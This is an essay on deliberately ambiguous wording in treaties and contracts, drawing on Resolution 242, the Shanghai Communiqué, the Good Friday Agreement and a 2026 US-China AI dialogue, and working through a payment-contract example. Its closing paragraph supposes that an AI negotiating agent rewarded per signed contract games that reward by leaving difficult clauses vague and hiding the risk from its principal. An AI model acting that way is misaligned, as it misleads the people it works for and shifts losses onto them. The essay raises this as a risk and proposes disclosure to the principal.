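Two companies may leave a term open because they know they disagree about it. Suppose the retailer wants "high-risk" to cover small first payments to new suppliers. The payments company refuses, because checking them would cost more than the fee brings in. The retailer can't sign a text that expressly excludes them, because its insurer would stop covering that kind of fraud. The companies agree on everything else, so they sign "flag every high-risk payment" and don't mention the small ones. Both get the rest of the deal immediately, and the dispute may never come up. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase often credited to Henry Kissinger.

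There are several ways to leave a point open, and they would cause a programmer different problems.

| Kind | What the text leaves open | In the payment contract | What a programmer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Which of two definite readings applies | "Within one hour of payment" (authorisation or settlement?) | A choice between two programs |
| Vagueness | Where the boundary of a term lies | "High-risk" without a cut-off | A number or a list |
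| Silence | What happens in a situation nobody mentioned | No rule for a day when B's system is down | A new rule |

Ambiguity is constructive only if both sides know about it. If B's company knew that the retailer read "high-risk" broadly and kept quiet about its own narrower reading, it would be exploiting the ambiguity, and a court would often hold it to the retailer's meaning. The case is less clear when both sides know they disagree and each expects to win the argument later.

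### Resolution 242 and the Shanghai Communiqué

In June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. That November, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242 (1967)* called for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" before "territories". The French version has "des territoires occupés", in which "des" combines "from" and "the". According to Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*, Israel holds that the resolution does not require it to leave all the territory, while almost all other UN members hold that it does.

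According to My Jewish Learning's *U.N. Security Council Resolution 242*, the negotiators replaced the earlier phrase "all the territories" with wording that was vague on purpose. Britain had drafted the resolution, and its foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament in 1969 that the omission of "all" was deliberate.

The missing "the" before "territories" in UN Security Council Resolution 242 is weaker evidence that Israel could keep some of the land than people often claim. A tenant who must "remove furniture brought into the flat" can't leave half of it behind, even though that phrase also lacks "the". The rest of the resolution gives each side something to cite, since it stresses "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war" but also every state's right to "secure and recognized boundaries". The omission made Israel's reading possible, but it didn't make the two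 readings equally strong.

The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and Israel, Egypt and Jordan accepted it as a basis for negotiation. Under a 1979 treaty with Egypt, Israel withdrew from all of the Sinai, which was most of the captured land. The parties have never agreed on what the resolution requires for the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States and China stated their views on Taiwan in separate paragraphs. China called Taiwan a province of China. In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and says that it "does not challenge that position". The United States thus reported the claim without adopting it. As PBS notes, it also did not say who should govern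 the one China, which Beijing and Taipei both claimed to govern.

The wording seems to have moved towards China's position during the talks. An apparent draft in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13* has the United States merely "take note" of the Chinese position, and describes that position without the claim that Taiwan is part of China.

Another problem arose when State Department officials finally saw the text and objected that it named every American defence treaty partner in Asia except Taiwan. The negotiators handled this by leaving all mention of the defence treaties out of the published version.

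In return, the two governments got a joint statement that neither would seek hegemony in the region and that normal relations were in every country's interest, as the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013) records. They established diplomatic relations in 1979. The English text of that year's communiqué kept "acknowledges", but the Chinese text used a verb closer to "recognises", so each government could cite its own version. They continued to argue over American arms sales to Taiwan, and in a 1982 communiqué reaffirmed the principles of 1972 without settling the island's status.

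The United States has also generally avoided saying whether it would defend Taiwan. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to discourage both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. It differs from an open clause because one government adopted it without anyone else's agreement.

### Weapons in Northern Ireland and water in the Jordan valley

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a government in which unionists and nationalists would share power. It left open what the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to do with its weapons, and when. In the British-Irish Council's copy of the agreement, all participants promise to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums. An earlier draft in the Quill Project, an archive of negotiations, had actual disarmament "beginning as soon as the agreement comes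 into force". The final text has no starting date and doesn't make disarmament a condition for holding office.

Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, could therefore say that it had promised only to use its influence. Many unionists expected the IRA to start disarming before Sinn Féin's members became ministers. The dispute delayed the new government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later. The two-year target passed in May 2000 before the IRA had given up any weapons. The IRA began disarming in 2001 and finished in 2005. Lasting power-sharing returned only in 2007.

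The delay was long, but without the open clause there would probably have been no agreement in 1998. The IRA's ceasefire largely held while the politicians argued, so the main harm from leaving the clause open was years without a working government.

The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan has a detailed water annex with no rule for drought. Each summer, Israel may pump 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River, leaving the rest to Jordan, and must send Jordan 20 million cubic metres from the Jordan River. Under a literal reading, a dry year reduces Jordan's share of the Yarmouk but leaves the amount Israel must deliver from the Jordan River unchanged. The annex doesn't specify whether a severe drought would excuse Israel from part of that delivery.

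The question came up in 1999, when Israel proposed a large cut in its water deliveries to Jordan after a very dry winter. Jordan answered that the treaty fixed the quantities without exceptions. The two governments settled the matter politically, and Israel largely kept up its deliveries. Itay Fischhendler, a geographer who published two studies of the treaty's ambiguities in 2008, links them to domestic politics. An explicit formula for sharing shortages would have shown each public what its government had conceded. But without one, the two governments had to negotiate during a drought, when neither had water to spare.

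### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a new arrangement under different names. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this statement and the Chinese State Council's, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI".

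The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry was more cautious, saying it "respects the US side's wording". Like "acknowledges" in 1972, "respects" falls short of adopting the wording. Two days later, the ministry's spokesman was still referring to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

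The different names are probably harmless for now. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the American term seems to cover the same technology as the Chinese one. The difference could cause trouble if somebody later read "super intelligence" as researchers usually do, to mean AI far more capable than people. An "SI incident" would then be a much rarer event than an "AI incident".

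The word "incident" appears in both statements and looks more likely to cause a dispute. One government might send a warning whenever an agent escapes from a test, while the other might send one only after serious damage. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments may have left these points open deliberately or may not have reached them yet.

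### When open wording helps

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended agreements of this general kind in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on a result without agreeing on the reason for it. Some want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and others for its use in medicine, but both groups can support the same law. People can also agree on a principle, such as free speech, while disagreeing about the cases it covers. Sunstein argues that such agreements let people with deep differences live under common rules, show each other respect and change their minds later.

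The two forms differ in whether a program can check them. A and B could agree on a list of suppliers whose payments B must always flag, even if A worries about fraud and B about bankruptcy. A program can check compliance with that list without knowing either reason. If A and B agree only on a principle and dispute which cases it covers, the program has nothing definite to check.

In 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 warned Iraq of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain claimed that it helped to authorise an invasion, while France and Russia disagreed. The international lawyer Michael Byers argued in 2004 that this intentional ambiguity was still valuable because it let both sides argue within the existing rules on the use of force. The benefit was modest, since the invasion went ahead anyway.

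Dražen Pehar, who studies diplomatic language, argued in *Use of Ambiguities in Peace Agreements* (2001) that ambiguous wording lets enemies agree on a text while each keeps its own view of the conflict. They can then stop fighting and argue about interpretation instead. But each side may then act on its own reading and treat the other's as bad faith. Fischhendler also warns in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008) that an ambiguity that helps parties sign may harm them later.

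The cases suggest that ambiguous wording works better when the disputed event may never happen, or when delay makes the dispute easier to settle, as it eventually did with the IRA's weapons. They also suggest that it works worse when the event is bound to happen, as drought is in the Jordan valley, or when one side controls the thing in dispute and can act on its own reading.

Scholars chose these well-known cases because the wording mattered, so they are weak evidence about how often ambiguity works. Broader comparisons are scarce, and most don't measure ambiguity. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Page Fortna compared ceasefires between states and found that stronger agreements, those with features such as demilitarised zones and joint commissions for disputes, tended to last longer. Shlomi Dinar and colleagues reported in 2015 that countries sharing a river cooperated more under treaties whose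 rules for dividing water were both specific and flexible.

Both findings count somewhat against ambiguous wording. But parties with an easier dispute can probably write more precise texts, which would make precision look more useful than it is. Neither study could include talks that collapsed because somebody insisted on a precise clause. A fair test would compare ambiguous agreements with those failed talks, and nobody appears to have done this on a large scale.

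### A clause that has to return a result

A diplomat can leave the word "territories" ambiguous, but a program that releases B's fee must classify a 300-euro payment to a new supplier as either high-risk or not. Suppose the agreed part of the contract is worth 10 to each company. If the contract also settles the disputed part, the company that gets its way gains another 6 and the other loses 14.

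| Contract | Retailer | Payments company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Small payments left open | 10 | 10 |
| Small payments included | 16 | −4 |
| Small payments excluded | −4 | 16 |

Each company would sign the open version but refuse one that settles the dispute against it. Suppose B's programmers leave out small payments when they turn the contract into code. If the retailer's agent notices, the retailer refuses and both companies lose 10. If it doesn't notice, B's programmers have settled the dispute, and the retailer ends up with a contract it would have rejected.

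Having to write the code could also lead to a better bargain. With small payments included, the two companies gain 12 in total, so the retailer could pay B's company 10 and leave each with 6. Whether that beats an open clause depends on how likely a dispute is. Let q be its probability, and suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and spends 4 on the argument. The open clause is then worth, on average,

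10 + q(½ × 6 − ½ × 14 − 4) = 10 − 8q

to each company. This is more than 6 only if the chance of a dispute is below 50%.

Overconfidence makes leaving a clause open look better than it is. If each side believes it has an 80% chance of winning a dispute, each values the open clause at 10 − 2q. Both would then prefer the open clause to a settlement worth 6 even if a dispute were certain, when the clause would really be worth only 2. The calculation also assumes that money can make up for losing the argument. That is often true of companies, but a payment would hardly have settled the dispute over the IRA's weapons.

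### Keeping a clause open in a verified contract

The simplest remedy is to leave the disputed clause out of the verifier. It would check the payments that both companies agree about, return "undecided" for small first payments, and refer those to people.

The companies must still decide what happens to the money in the meantime. If the program pays B's fee unless somebody proves a breach, B's reading applies in practice until the retailer overturns it. If the program withholds the whole fee until they resolve the question, B's company is under pressure to give in. They could reduce both problems by releasing most of the fee automatically and holding back only an amount that reflects the disputed work.

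Another option is to name an arbiter with authority over the disputed question. The commission in Northern Ireland could verify that weapons were gone, but it had no power to decide whether Sinn Féin could hold office before that happened. The parties must also be unsure how the arbiter will rule, or the likely loser will refuse to sign.

A fixed language model is less suitable as the arbiter because each company could try the disputed payments on a copy before signing. A panel of fraud investigators is slower and more expensive, but neither company can test in advance how it would rule.

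The companies could also delay the definition. For example, they could run the service for three months, see how many small first payments turn out to be fraudulent and then agree on a test. They would need a rule for what happens if they can't agree, and the side that rule favours would have a reason to stall. One solution is that each company proposes a test at the deadline and an arbiter chooses one of the two without changing it. Both companies would then have a reason to be moderate, because an extreme proposal would probably lose.

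Each of these remedies requires a record that the clause was deliberately left open. Without one, an auditor can't tell a compromise from a misunderstanding. For example, when the agents test "high-risk" on shared cases, both could answer "neutral" for small first payments, and the contract could list those payments as undecided.

But recording that a point is undecided can defeat the purpose of leaving it ambiguous. Governments often leave a clause open so that each can tell its public that it won. The retailer wanted to avoid an express exclusion because of its insurer, and an entry listing small payments as undecided might worry the insurer nearly as much. If the clause works only because the insurer doesn't know about the disagreement, the companies are shifting a risk onto the insurer without its agreement.

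Principals also need to know which clauses their agents have left ambiguous. An agent rewarded for each signed contract may learn to use vague wording on every difficult point and leave its principal to deal with the dispute months later. Before signing, the agent should have to show its principal each ambiguous clause, the reading it expects the other side to adopt, and what the principal would lose if that reading prevailed.
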